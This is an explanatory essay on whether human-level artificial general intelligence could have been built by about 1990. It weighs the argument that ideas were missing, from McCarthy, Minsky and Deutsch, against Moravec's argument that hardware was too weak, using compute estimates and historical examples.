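# Could human-level artificial general intelligence have been built decades earlier?

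## What the claim says and what would make it true

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a computer system that can learn and do nearly all the intellectual work that people do, not just selected tasks such as chess or translation. Researchers have pursued it since the field of artificial intelligence got its name in the mid-1950s. Nobody had built one by 1990, and researchers have long disagreed about why. Some blame slow computers, some blame missing ideas, and others think governments and companies never put enough money and people on the problem.

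This disagreement leads to a historical claim that the technology for a complete human-level general intelligence already existed by the late 1980s. On this view, the machines were good enough, but people lacked the knowledge of what to program into them, or the determination to find out.

Parts of the claim predate the 1980s. When John McCarthy introduced the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, the founding event of AI research, he conceded that the computers of the day might lack the speed and memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions. But in a passage that the roboticist Rodney Brooks quotes, he held that "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity" but people's inability to write programs that made full use of the machines they had.

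Between 2011 and 2013, Alexander Kruel emailed researchers questions about AI. In his *Q&A with experts on risks from AI #3*, the independent scientist J. Storrs Hall says that all the world's computers in 1970 "might possibly have sufficed to run one human-equivalent program". This remark is only about computing capacity. Hall was arguing that such a program could never have done the work of making itself superhuman, because it would already have been using all the world's hardware.

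The AI researcher Ben Goertzel emphasized effort. In *Never work with children or animals … or humans*, Chace recounts a talk from nearly twenty years earlier in which Goertzel argued that a decade would be enough to reach the singularity (roughly, the time when machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence) "if we really tried". That talk dates from the 2000s, when computers were far faster than in 1988, so it doesn't directly support the late-1980s claim, and neither do the other statements. But it is easy to move from one statement to another, from "the machines had the capacity" to "we could have done it", and this causes most of the confusion about the subject.

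### Four claims that sound like one

Compute is the amount of calculation a computer performs or can perform. Engineers usually count it in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and measure a machine's speed in FLOP/s, the number of such operations per second. Older writers often use MIPS, millions of computer instructions per second. MIPS and FLOP/s do not convert exactly, since many instructions only move data, but the difference is small for comparisons across decades.

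Most present-day AI systems learn from data before anyone uses them. Training is the calculation by which the system learns. Running, which specialists also call inference, is the calculation it needs each time somebody uses the finished product. With those words in hand, the late-1980s claim comes apart into four:

- The running claim: a computer of the time could have run a finished AGI program, if someone had handed it over.
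- The training claim: a computer of the time could have done the learning that produces such a program, within a tolerable number of years.
- The discovery claim: people of the time could have found out how to do it.
- The money claim: bigger budgets would have got them there.

The running claim can be true while the training claim is false, because running a system depends on the computer's speed and training it depends on the total amount of computation. William Uther, a computer scientist who also answered Kruel, touched on this distinction when he asked what "human level AGI" meant. He wanted to know whether Kruel had in mind a system that would be as smart as a 20-year-old after twenty years of learning, and whether he meant the system before or after those years.

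A machine could be fast enough to run a human-level program but too slow to produce it through learning in any practical amount of time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a finished program thinks at human pace on a machine that does a billion operations per second. Twenty years is about 630 million seconds, so running the program through twenty years of experience would take about 6 × 10^17 operations. If the learning method needs a thousand times as many operations, producing the program on that machine would take twenty thousand years.

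A program that people write by hand needs no training in this sense, and many researchers in the 1980s hoped to write the knowledge in directly. The training claim does not apply to their approach, so the question becomes how many person-years it would take to write an AGI.

The training claim also doesn't imply the discovery claim. A learning method might fit comfortably on a 1988 supercomputer, yet people might find it only after years of experiments on much larger machines. It might also depend on mathematics that nobody had worked out yet, or on an idea that looked hopeless until somebody with spare computing power tried it.

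The money claim is stronger still. A clever or lucky person can find an idea that a well-funded programme would miss, because funders tend to back methods already in favour. The large government programmes of the 1980s, in Japan, the United States and elsewhere, had to choose what to fund. The money claim is also unusual because money buys hardware as well as people. Someone could consistently deny that any computer in 1988 was powerful enough and still believe that a sufficiently rich project would have built one that was.

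### When AGI is possible

A single condition ties the four claims together. Write C(t) for the compute available at time t, and K(t) for what people know at that time about how to make intelligence. Write R(K) for the required compute, meaning the least compute with which anyone could build an AGI given knowledge K. Then AGI is possible at time t when

C(t) ≥ R(K(t)).

Available compute grows as machines get faster and cheaper. Required compute falls as knowledge grows, because better methods reach the same result with less calculation. The gap between the two therefore narrows over time, and either change can account for most of the narrowing.

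The idea comes from *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. It opens with an imaginary conversation, set in 1988, between Yudkowsky and Hans Moravec, a roboticist who had graphed computing power over time and marked the point where it would match the brain. Yudkowsky replies that the date of AGI depends on three things: how computing power grows, how knowledge grows, and how much computing power AGI would need at each level of knowledge. We can graph the first, but the second is much harder to measure, and we know almost nothing about the third. A forecast fails if any one of them is unknown.

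Supercomputers passed Moravec's figure of ten trillion operations per second earlier than he had projected. Japan's Earth Simulator ran at about 35 trillion in 2002, but no AGI followed. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher commenting under the essay, thought Yudkowsky had read Moravec uncharitably. He read Moravec as giving a date for the hardware and leaving the date for the intelligence itself quite open. Either way, the three factors remain as much a problem for historians as for forecasters. We know how fast the computers of 1988 were, which gives us C but not R.

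R also differs between the four claims. For the running claim, K is the best knowledge anyone will ever have, because the imaginary program may come from any future. R is then as low as it can be, which makes this claim the easiest of the four to satisfy. The training claim uses the same K but also counts the compute needed for learning. For the discovery claim, K is limited to knowledge that people could have reached by about 1990, starting from what they knew at the time. For the money claim, both C and K may rise above their historical values, but only as far as extra spending would have raised them.

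Three qualifications are worth making, because later arguments depend on them.

R may not have a finite value when knowledge is poor. Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter under Yudkowsky's essay, asked whether chatbots in the style of ELIZA could compete with GPT-3 if they were scaled up far enough. ELIZA was a 1960s program that answered typed sentences by matching patterns in them, and GPT-3 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. The answer is surely no. Mark Xu suggested in the same discussion that more hardware improves each method only within a certain range of compute, beyond which the gains fall steeply. If so, perhaps no computer of any size would have been enough with the methods of 1990. That would show that ideas were missing, but not that only ideas were missing, since the right ideas might still have needed a bigger machine than 1990 could offer.

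K also depends on C. Carl Shulman, who has written extensively on AI forecasting, pointed out in the same thread that more compute also helps researchers indirectly, because they can run more experiments and methods that work best at large scale become more attractive. He noted that compute has historically grown by many orders of magnitude and the human labour going into AI by only a few, and concluded that hardware explains more of the progress. Kosoy objected that labour determines how fast knowledge grows rather than its total, so a constant number of researchers still adds to it every year. Her objection seems correct as far as it goes, but it doesn't address Shulman's point about experiments, which counts against the idea that the right ideas could have turned up in 1985 without faster computers to test them on.

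Finally, C is not really one number, because a computer needs both memory and speed, and plenty of one does not always make up for a shortage of the other. Charlie Steiner, also commenting there, gave the example of Stockfish, a modern chess program that beats older programs on equal hardware, except on older machines that lack the memory to load it.

Meeting the condition makes AGI possible, but somebody still has to build it. The absence of an AGI in 1990 therefore does not show which side of the inequality fell short, or whether either did.

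### Computers and AI in about 1990

Moravec puts the supercomputers of the period at roughly a billion calculations per second and a billion bytes of memory. Only a few institutions could afford one, and they wanted it mostly for work such as weather modeling and weapons physics. Ordinary AI researchers used much slower machines.

Expert systems were the branch of AI that made money. Each was a collection of if-then rules that programmers wrote after questioning specialists. A company might use one to check that the parts in a customer's order were compatible, or a bank might use one to screen loan applications. Such a system could do well within its subject but had no rules for anything outside it.

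Neural networks were becoming popular again after a long lull. A neural network consists of many simple connected units, and it learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of the connections. The idea dates from 1943, and McCarthy's introduction already listed getting "neuron nets" to form concepts as a topic. The revival owed much to a 1986 paper in which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a procedure for working out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusting it accordingly. Networks then typically had thousands of connections, while large ones today have many billions. Today's systems descend from this work, so at least one essential piece of K had been published by 1990.

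The field's failure to build an AGI is weaker evidence that AGI was impossible if most researchers had turned to other goals. Open Philanthropy (2016), in a review of past AI forecasts, cites Moravec's recollection that McCarthy founded the Stanford AI project in 1963 to build "a fully intelligent machine in a decade". But the excitement of the early 1980s was about commercially useful expert systems, not human-level machines.

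### What counts as complete

The word "complete" in the claim rules out a machine that excels at only one task. People in the field once thought one task might be enough. In a 1983 passage that Open Philanthropy quotes, Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck recall that the young AI scientists of the 1950s and 60s believed that understanding the essence of great chess playing meant reaching the core of human intellectual behaviour. But it turned out that a machine can play great chess and still lack nearly every other human intellectual ability.

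Later definitions are broader. Kruel asked his experts about AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. The final wording, preserved in Gyrodiot's *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (2020), adds "or better, perhaps unevenly". In Kruel's *Q&A with experts on risks from AI #2*, Nils Nilsson, one of the field's founders, replaces the question with one about when AI could do around 80% of human jobs at least as well as people do. Readers of the interview soon asked how to count jobs, and whether a job held by one person should count as much as one held by millions.

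The Remote Labor Index is a similar present-day measure. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well, in evaluators' judgment, as the human professionals whom clients had paid to do them. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Newer agents have since scored well above that. A complete AGI in the sense of the historical claim would have to do about as well as the professionals, and on a much wider range of work than freelance projects delivered online.

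People disagree about whether today's systems already qualify as AGI. Four academics at the University of California San Diego argue that AGI has arrived, in a Comment in *Nature* that Johnson summarises for the university. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the field, thinks it is not even close. In an October 2025 lecture reported by R&D World, he called large language models "deeply flawed imitators". The best score on the Remote Labor Index that month was 2.5%, and the rise since then counts against his view that AGI is not close, though it doesn't settle what AGI is. Bergmann and Downie (2024), in an IBM explainer titled *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, find no academic consensus on what would qualify.

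Whether any existing system counts as an AGI matters because it bears on R, the least compute an AGI would require. If everyone agreed that some system qualified, one could add up the compute used to train it and the compute it uses when it runs. Those totals would be an upper bound on R, given what is known in 2026. R could be much lower, because nobody has shown that today's methods use close to the least compute possible.

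Without an agreed system, humans are the only example that all sides accept, and Uther called them "only an existence proof". A brain proves that general intelligence can exist in something of a certain size, but its existence doesn't establish how many FLOP/s it performs.

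## The view that only ideas were missing

Several founders of the field guessed that thinking takes fairly little computation, and that the machines they had, or would soon have, could do it if anyone knew what program to write. Few of them said that people could have found that program by any particular date, and John McCarthy clearly doubted it.

### Turing's sixty programmers

Before the field of artificial intelligence had a name, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game, now better known as the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He expected that in about fifty years a computer with 10^9 binary digits of storage would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes of questions.

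Turing based his figure of 10^9 binary digits on estimates of the brain's storage, which ranged from 10^10 to 10^15. He leaned towards the low end and supposed that most of this storage held visual impressions, with only a very small fraction used for the higher kinds of thinking. He would have been surprised if the imitation game required more than 10^9, at least against a blind man. Engineers in 1950 could already build memories of 10^7 binary digits, so capacity had to grow about a hundredfold.

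Turing thought computers were probably already fast enough. The parts that correspond to nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do, and he counted this as a margin of safety. The remaining problem was programming. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so "about sixty workers, working steadily through the fifty years" might finish the job if they threw nothing away.

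Sixty people each writing a thousand digits a day for fifty years produce 60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 digits, or about 1.1 × 10^9, which is the whole storage capacity. Turing's figure is therefore the time sixty people need to fill the memory by hand if they already know what to write, not an estimate of how hard the problem is. In 2018, Brooks compared Turing's 3,000 programmer-years with the million or more person-years he thought researchers had put into AI since 1956 without coming close. The comparison is rough because most of that work went into separate projects rather than one big program, but it suggests that finding out what to write takes most of the work.

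Turing also wanted a quicker method, so he proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain resembles a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets. An experimenter would teach one "child machine", see how well it learned, alter it and try again. This process would work like mutation and natural selection, but faster, because an experimenter who can find the cause of a weakness can often think of a fix. Turing had already taught one such machine a few things. But he didn't estimate how much computation all this learning would take, so his estimate has no bearing on the claim about training.

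Turing's memory figure looks reasonable today. A storage of 10^9 binary digits is 125 million bytes, an eighth of what Moravec gives for a supercomputer of about 1990. His speed argument is weaker. If each part is a thousand times faster than a nerve cell, one processor can do the work of about a thousand nerve cells by simulating them in turn, and a brain has tens of billions. Turing could have replied that higher thinking uses few of them, but he offered no evidence. A five-minute conversation is also a much more limited goal than complete AGI. He admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature".

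### McCarthy and the computers of 1977

McCarthy (2007) makes the boldest claim about old hardware in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, a set of questions and answers for lay readers. He thought the computers of thirty years earlier were "fast enough if only we knew how to program them", though he noted that some people think AI requires much faster computers as well as new ideas. Thirty years before 2007 is 1977, when the fastest computer, the Cray-1, peaked at about 160 million FLOP/s. His claim is therefore stronger than the one about late-1980s computers.

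He reasoned that whenever a computer needs a lot of calculation to do as well as a person, its programmers have failed to understand the mechanisms the person uses. His standard example was chess, because the programs that beat champions examined millions of positions per second, which no human player does.

*Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, 1978), a draft for an encyclopedia, gives a clearer example. A chess master wrote a program that looked four moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, and considered seven plausible moves at each step, which gives 7 × 7 × 7 × 7 = 2,401 final positions. He overlooked a shortcut that every player uses. Suppose you have found a move that keeps the game level and are considering another. If the opponent could answer the new move by taking your queen, you reject it without checking the opponent's other replies. Programmers call the systematic version of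 this alpha-beta search. It finds a move as good as the full search does, and if the program tries the best moves first, it examines only 97 of the 2,401 positions (7² + 7² − 1).

That is a roughly 25-fold saving on the same machine, from an idea that the chess master used whenever he played. McCarthy suspected that the programs of 1978 lacked other features of human play that would seem "equally obvious once pointed out".

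McCarthy later gave this thought its best-known form in a recorded talk, *AI will be simple*. If AI takes 200 years, he said, the hardest part of the textbook to write will be the explanation of why nobody thought of it 200 years earlier. The subject lies on the surface of our minds, but we are bad at observing our own mental processes. Leibniz invented binary numbers but missed propositional calculus, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", which George Boole worked out 150 years later. Boole in turn missed predicate calculus, which adds "all" and "some".

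None of these steps needed a computer, so they are good evidence that ideas can come slowly even when hardware isn't the obstacle. They also count against the view that people could have had the remaining ideas by 1990. McCarthy seems to have seen this. His interview notes *AI: The Second Wave* (1987) mention conceptual problems "not even formulated" and put human-level intelligence "between 5 and 500 years" away. He pointed out that it took a hundred years to get from Mendel to the genetic code. He accepted the running claim for the machines of the 1970s but would not commit to the discovery claim for any date.

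McCarthy's principle about heavy calculation has had a mixed record since. In 2007 he called the poor play of Go programs a "scandalous weakness". He thought they lacked a mechanism that people use, which is to divide the board into smaller positions, analyse each one and then work out how they interact. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, and its designers had not written that mechanism into it. They trained neural networks on records of human games and on games that the program played against itself, using far more calculation than any computer of 1977 could have supplied. New ideas were essential, but they were about how to use a lot of hardware well. McCarthy could have answered that a method needing much less computation has yet to be found, but he could have said that whatever happened.

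### Why nobody had built HAL

HAL is the talking, reasoning computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). As the year 2001 approached, people asked where the real one was. Marvin Minsky, McCarthy and Ray Kurzweil gave their answers on separate occasions, though histories of AI often set them side by side as if the three had been debating.

According to *Is that free will as in free code or free beer*, Minsky, who co-founded AI research at MIT and had advised the makers of the film, told a conference of game developers in spring 2001 why AI had not worked yet. He saw hardly any progress on common sense or general intelligence since the mid-1970s. He said researchers had turned instead to neural networks, statistical methods and genetic algorithms, which develop solutions by imitating evolution.

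Minsky kept to this diagnosis for the rest of the decade. In *2001 is Past, but where is Hal?* (2008), he complained that physicists win Nobel Prizes for recognising the deficiencies of a theory while AI researchers hide limitations to keep their investors. In an interview for Web of Stories, he counted only 20 or 30 people with support to work full time on theories of normal human reasoning. Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory from 1972 to 1997, said in MIT Technology Review's *Unthinking Machines* (2011) that things "went wrong in the '80s". He partly blamed early commercialisation and the decline in funding after the Cold War, but mainly blamed the field's division into ever-narrower specialties, each devoted to its own technique.

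McCarthy pointed to conceptual problems that nobody had solved, however much attention they received. One is the qualification problem. A program that plans to cross a river by rowboat has to know that the oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken and fit each other. Somebody can always think of another condition, so no list is ever complete. People assume that the boat is usable until something suggests otherwise, such as a leak. Classical logic doesn't permit this, because a new fact never cancels an earlier conclusion. McCarthy spent years on "non-monotonic" logics, in which it can. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), he said that the problem of representing common-sense knowledge was still unsolved, or at best partly solved, and that nobody can know when the necessary new ideas will turn up.

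Kurzweil, an inventor who had worked on speech recognition, blamed the hardware. In the Los Angeles Times (1997) he based his argument on the growth in microprocessor speed, which he projected to 2030, and he later settled on 2029 as the year of human-level AI. McCarthy was unimpressed by the chapter on AI in Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, which he found consisted mainly of references to demonstrations. Kurzweil's date looks much better now than it did in 2007. But even if it is right, that won't prove that hardware was the reason, since knowledge has grown over the same years.

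The physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram took the ideas view further than any of them. In the novel of *2001*, HAL starts work in Illinois in January 1997, and admirers held a birthday party there. Wolfram (1997), in *HAL Isn’t Here?*, told them that slow technology was the wrong explanation for HAL's absence, which was "basically just an accident" and could have gone either way. This amounts to both the discovery claim and the running claim. But if the odds had been anything like even, one would expect at least one of the many groups that tried, in several countries and over four decades, to have succeeded.

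Minsky was right that programs lacked common sense, but he seems to have been wrong about where to look for it. He wrote in his 2008 slides that no program could tell a dog from a cat or answer the questions that a four-year-old can. Both complaints were fair at the time. Within a few years, neural networks trained on labelled photographs could tell dogs from cats, and language models have since learned to answer those questions and much harder ones. These models represent words as long lists of numbers, and in the 2001 talk Minsky had dismissed learning from such lists as an intellectual dead end.

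### Philosophy and wrong turns

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, thinks programmers have been working from a mistaken philosophy. His essay *Creative Blocks* (2012) starts from the universality of computation, which means that a general-purpose computer can imitate any physical object as closely as you like, if it has the right program and enough time and memory. Brains are physical objects, so an AGI must be possible. Yet Deutsch saw no progress towards one in the previous sixty years.

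Deutsch traces the trouble to the creation of new explanations, which he considers the special ability of human minds. Many AI researchers assume that a mind gets its knowledge by extrapolating from past experience. Deutsch, following the philosopher Karl Popper, holds that nobody gets knowledge that way, and that people instead guess at explanations and then criticise the guesses. He points out that for decades every calendar he saw showed a year beginning with 19, yet he was not surprised when years began to start with 20, because he relied on his explanation of how calendars work and not on the pattern.

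Deutsch argues that programmers can't create an AGI by specifying the right outputs, because nobody can list new explanations in advance. He thinks the field first needs a philosophical theory of how minds create explanations, and he expects no progress from bigger computers until it has one. In a reply, Goertzel put more of the blame on limited funding.

The argument from universality supports the historical claim less than it may appear to, because it assumes "enough time and memory", and the dispute about 1988 is over whether computers had enough of either. Turing also required his universal machine to have adequate storage and work fast enough. Language models learn by predicting the next piece of a text, which is about as close to extrapolation from experience as a method can get. Deutsch's theory gave no reason to expect that such systems would ever complete freelance projects to a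 professional standard, but they now complete a growing share of those in the Remote Labor Index.

In *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023), Peter Voss and Mlađan Jovanović argue that the field took a wrong theoretical path. Voss, an entrepreneur, helped coin the term AGI in 2002. They distinguish external from internal intelligence. If a programmer works out how to solve a problem and writes the solution down, the intelligence is external because it is the programmer's. A general system would have to acquire knowledge and skills by itself, continuously while it operates.

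Voss and Jovanović think that even a project with the right aim tends to drift away from it, into what they call the "Narrow AI trap". Funders and colleagues want results soon, and the quickest way to raise a test score is for staff to supply the ingenuity themselves. The pair think today's statistical methods make the problem worse. Most leading researchers come from statistics, mathematics or formal logic, and in the pair's opinion this background makes it almost impossible for them to see what a mind requires. Their companion paper, *Concepts is All You Need* (2023), lists the neglected ingredients, chiefly real-time learning and a good way to represent concepts, and describes progress as slower than "expected or necessary".

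Voss and his co-author wrote in 2023 that hardware may not be a major bottleneck "at this time", which doesn't directly support a claim about 1988. They also forecast that language models were extremely unlikely to grow into AGI with relatively minor enhancements, and that forecast looks less safe now that such models can do more. Their own theory has also had a test of sorts. By 2023, Voss's company had used its concept-based design, Aigo, for research and commercial products for about twenty years, on steadily faster computers, and the pair still described it as something they were extending towards AGI. They would say that they were short of money. But if the right theory were enough to make a 1988 computer intelligent, one would expect twenty years of work on better computers to have achieved more.

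### Does a program that fits exist?

These diagnoses share a common argument. Brains are physical, so intelligence needs only a finite amount of machinery. Evolution shaped that machinery for living cells, which have to grow, feed themselves and send signals at a tiny fraction of the speed of electronics. A programmer has none of these handicaps and should be able to manage with less machinery. The methods we know are also often far from the best possible, as the chess master's program was.

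All three steps are plausible. Let B be the speed a computer needs to imitate a working brain, R\* the required compute in the running claim, and C the speed of a computer in 1988. The existence of brains shows that R\* ≤ B, and the point about evolution suggests that R\* is smaller than B. But the running claim needs R\* ≤ C, which follows only if B was already below C or if R\* is far enough below B.

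On Moravec's figures for the brain and for the supercomputers of the time, R\* would have to be at least ten thousand times smaller than B. (Other estimates, such as one by the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, would change the size of the gap.)

Savings on that scale do happen. The direct method of splitting a sound recording into its component frequencies takes about n² steps for n measurements. The fast Fourier transform gives the same answer in about n × log₂ n steps. For a million measurements, that is about 20 million steps instead of a trillion, a 50,000-fold saving.

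Sorting is different because a better idea could barely reduce the number of comparisons it takes. Any method that sorts a list by comparing items in pairs needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case. For a million items, that minimum is about 18.5 million, and merge sort, a method from the 1940s, needs at most about 19 million. Sorting is also a counterexample to McCarthy's principle that heavy calculation always shows a lack of understanding, since we understand sorting very well and a list of a million items can still take millions of comparisons.

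Nobody knows whether intelligence is more like frequency analysis or more like sorting. It is probably a mixture, which weakens the claim that older computers could have run human-level AI, because methods that need little computation for nine abilities aren't enough if even the best method for the tenth needs a lot. Evolution also gives us reason to think the brain is efficient. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, so wasteful wiring would have been a disadvantage to our ancestors, and evolution had hundreds of millions of years to reduce it. A brain also keeps its memory in the same place as its processing and runs billions of cells at once. A 1988 computer had to pass everything through one or a few processors, and might well have needed more operations than the brain to do the same work.

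The huge number of possible programs doesn't show that a suitable one exists. A billion bytes of memory can hold 2^8,000,000,000 different programs, and people have tried a tiny share of them. McCarthy noted that proving a program to be the shortest for its job, or close to it, is an unsolvable problem in general. So sceptics can't easily show that no program small enough for an old computer would do, but their failure to show this isn't evidence that one would.

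The people who hold this view also disagree about what was missing. McCarthy wanted better logic for common sense. Minsky wanted a program to combine many ways of representing the same thing, and he began his 2001 talk by criticising logic. Deutsch wants a theory of explanation, and Voss and Jovanović want a system that forms concepts as it goes along. None of them had a working program whose operations anyone could count, so their opinions about how fast a computer AGI would need were expert guesses. Each may have been partly right. If so, a 1980s project would have had to find several missing ideas and make them work together, which makes success by 1990 less likely than if only one idea had been missing.

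## The view that computers were too weak

Hans Moravec came to the opposite conclusion as a doctoral student in McCarthy's laboratory at Stanford. He was trying to make a vehicle steer around obstacles with a television camera, and he thought the computers he had were hopelessly slow for it. He made the case first in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976) and then in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976, revised 1978). He estimated that the machines were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match the nervous system at tasks it is specially wired for, such as seeing.

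His program needed several minutes for each picture. He often couldn't tell whether a change had helped until the program had processed tens of pictures, which took hours. Some promising ideas would have made it another 10 or 100 times slower, so a single test would have run for days or weeks. One was to take pictures more often than every two feet. This needed hardly any new programming and would almost certainly have helped, but it would have taken too much computer time.

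Slow computers therefore also kept him from finding out what a good vision program would look like, so this argument counts against the discovery claim as well as the running claim. Moravec compared the problem to early flight. It is very hard to design an aeroplane that flies at all with a weak engine, but a strong engine can get even a bad design off the ground, and its builders can improve it after seeing it fly. He wrote that AI researchers were looking for methods that need little computation "even where there is no evidence that they exist".

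McCarthy answered within three weeks, in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He doubted that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even on machines a billion times faster, a thousand times the speedup Moravec was asking for. As a test, he proposed that if speed were all that was missing, somebody should be able to demonstrate a program that sees as well as a person, but very slowly. On Moravec's figures, a PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, would need 160,000 seconds (about 44 hours) to do for one picture what the human visual system does in a tenth of a second. A newer model would need about nine hours.

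McCarthy was right that ideas were missing, but his numbers may also explain why they were hard to find. If Moravec needed tens of pictures to judge a change, then at nine hours a picture, testing each change would have taken him at least a week. McCarthy himself allowed that the shortest path to AI "may well include" the million-fold increase in computing power, but he kept his claim about what the computers could run.

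### Moravec's ladder

Two decades later, Moravec (1998) generalized the complaint in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, arguing that AI improves at the pace its researchers get faster machines. His main evidence was thirty years of work on machine vision, in which he ordered the tasks by the computing speed each needs to run in real time.

| Speed | What a vision program can do |
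|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Track a white line, or a white spot on a mottled background |
| 10 MIPS | Follow complicated patches of grey, as smart bombs, cruise missiles and early self-driving vans did |
| 100 MIPS | Follow less predictable things such as roads, as the Navlab vehicles did on long trips |
| 1,000 MIPS | Get a coarse three-dimensional sense of the surroundings |
| 10,000 MIPS | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter |

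The 10,000 MIPS entry is an extrapolation. Moravec based it on programs that did the job in about an hour at 10 MIPS, which would take under four seconds on a machine a thousand times faster. These slow programs are the best evidence in the ladder for this view, because the method already existed and only speed kept a moving robot from using it. At the lower entries, programs and machines improved together, so we can't tell from the ladder which of them made the difference.

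Programs for reading printed text followed a similar course. Good ones appeared at the end of the 1980s, when widely available computers reached 10 MIPS. They used detectors for parts of letters that programmers had built by hand. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, some programs could learn an unusual typeface from examples. In 1992, a group at Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated Sphinx II, which could recognize speech from any English speaker, with a vocabulary of several thousand words. It ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of special circuitry.

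Moravec noticed that programming methods changed as computers got faster. At 1 MIPS, the best programs were hand-crafted for efficiency. At 100 MIPS, a program could weigh so many possibilities and have so many adjustable numbers that learning set those numbers better than overworked programmers could. This fits Shulman's point that faster machines change which ideas look attractive. But Sphinx II also learned from hundreds of hours of speech by thousands of volunteers, which a faster processor would not have supplied.

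Robin Hanson, an economist who commented on the essay, thought the examples were a biased sample. He argued that many AI researchers had avoided vision, speech and chess because they expected speed to matter there. They worked instead on problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge, and Moravec had offered no evidence that those problems followed the same rule. Moravec replied that McCarthy and others had made a "giant mistake" in trying to get intelligence from the conscious surface of thought alone, when most thought is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second. That is his opinion about how minds work, and it doesn't really answer Hanson's objection that the sample was biased.

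He makes a better argument in *Ripples and Puddles*, where he grants that the ideas-only view can seem plausible for reasoning but calls it "preposterous for sensing". Eyes and ears take in megabytes of data every second. A 1-MIPS computer can't carry out even one instruction per byte, so it would have to ignore most of the data, however clever its program. Unlike the ladder, this argument sets a minimum for the required compute that holds however much researchers know, but the minimum is low. A 1990 supercomputer could have performed hundreds of operations on each byte, and an AGI that worked only through text would take in a few dozen bytes per second at human reading speed.

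### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec also thought weak computers explained why AI had disappointed people for so long. He wrote that general computer power grew a hundred-thousand-fold between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to an individual AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS. AI researchers got cheaper computers instead of faster ones. For most of the 1970s they used a PDP-10, which cost about half a million dollars new and ran at just under 1 MIPS. They could get the same speed from a $100,000 VAX in the early 1980s, a $10,000 workstation a few years later, and a $1,000 personal computer in 1990. Speeds then rose to 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and drive across the country.

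The data in his appendix fit this account a little less neatly. They list a PDP-1 from 1960 at 0.12 MIPS and a Sun-3 workstation from 1986 at about 2 MIPS, a 17-fold rise. The 100,000-fold growth also fits calculation per dollar better than the speed of the biggest machines, which rose about 2,500-fold, from 0.33 MIPS for the IBM 7090 in 1959 to 824 MIPS for the Cray-2 in 1985. Even so, AI researchers clearly fell far behind.

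Much faster computers existed, which is a problem for the view that computers were too weak. The Cray-1 was over 200 times as fast as a PDP-10. If AI programs were stuck at 1 MIPS, the obstacle was at least partly what people chose to buy and who got to use it. Moravec complained about this in the 1970s. He thought researchers kept quiet about how inadequate their machines were, partly because saying so might make AI look impractical and lose them funding. He thought they used weaker computers than they had to as a result.

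When Hanson asked in 1998, Moravec gave two reasons why AI researchers had not used more powerful computers. McCarthy and others had taught generations of students that more power was unnecessary. More importantly, the field never had the money. He estimated that everything AI researchers had spent on computers over the decades, which came to millions, would not have bought one serious supercomputer.

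Cheaper ways to get high speed had also disappointed researchers. A few AI laboratories received a Connection Machine, a computer made of thousands of tiny processors. Moravec tried half a dozen ways to fit his robot program onto one with 4,096 processors, but never got more than about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 MIPS from the computer on his desk.

Chess was the visible exception, because computer companies lent chess programmers their fastest machines for the publicity. Programs improved steadily until IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. This is about as close as the history comes to a controlled comparison, since chess programmers worked in the same decades as other AI researchers but had much more computing power. But chess is only one game, and it benefits unusually from faster computers because a program plays better simply by looking further ahead. Włodzisław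 Duch, another commenter, gave Japan's Fifth Generation project of the 1980s as a counterexample. The project had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform, but Duch said "not much came out of it".

If AI researchers had been given a Cray-2 in 1985, they would have been close to coarse three-dimensional vision more than a decade early, according to Moravec's estimates of the computing power that vision tasks need. But Moravec also estimated, by scaling up from the retina, that human performance would take 100 million MIPS, about 120,000 times the speed of a Cray-2. If he was even roughly right, a generous budget would have produced much better robots but not AGI.

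Hanson asked Moravec whether it would then make sense to fire most AI researchers and give the rest supercomputers. Moravec gave an example in which the cost of computing halves every year and 1,000 researchers have enough computing power in year 20. On the same total budget, ten researchers with a supercomputer each would have enough in year 14. A hundredfold increase is only about 6.6 doublings (log₂ 100), so concentrating the money gains less than seven years. At the two-year doubling that he gives for the decades after the war, it would gain about thirteen. He doubted that ten people could make all the discoveries in time, because many contributions depend on luck, "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". This is quite a large concession, because it makes the number of people trying things a limit on progress separate from computing power.

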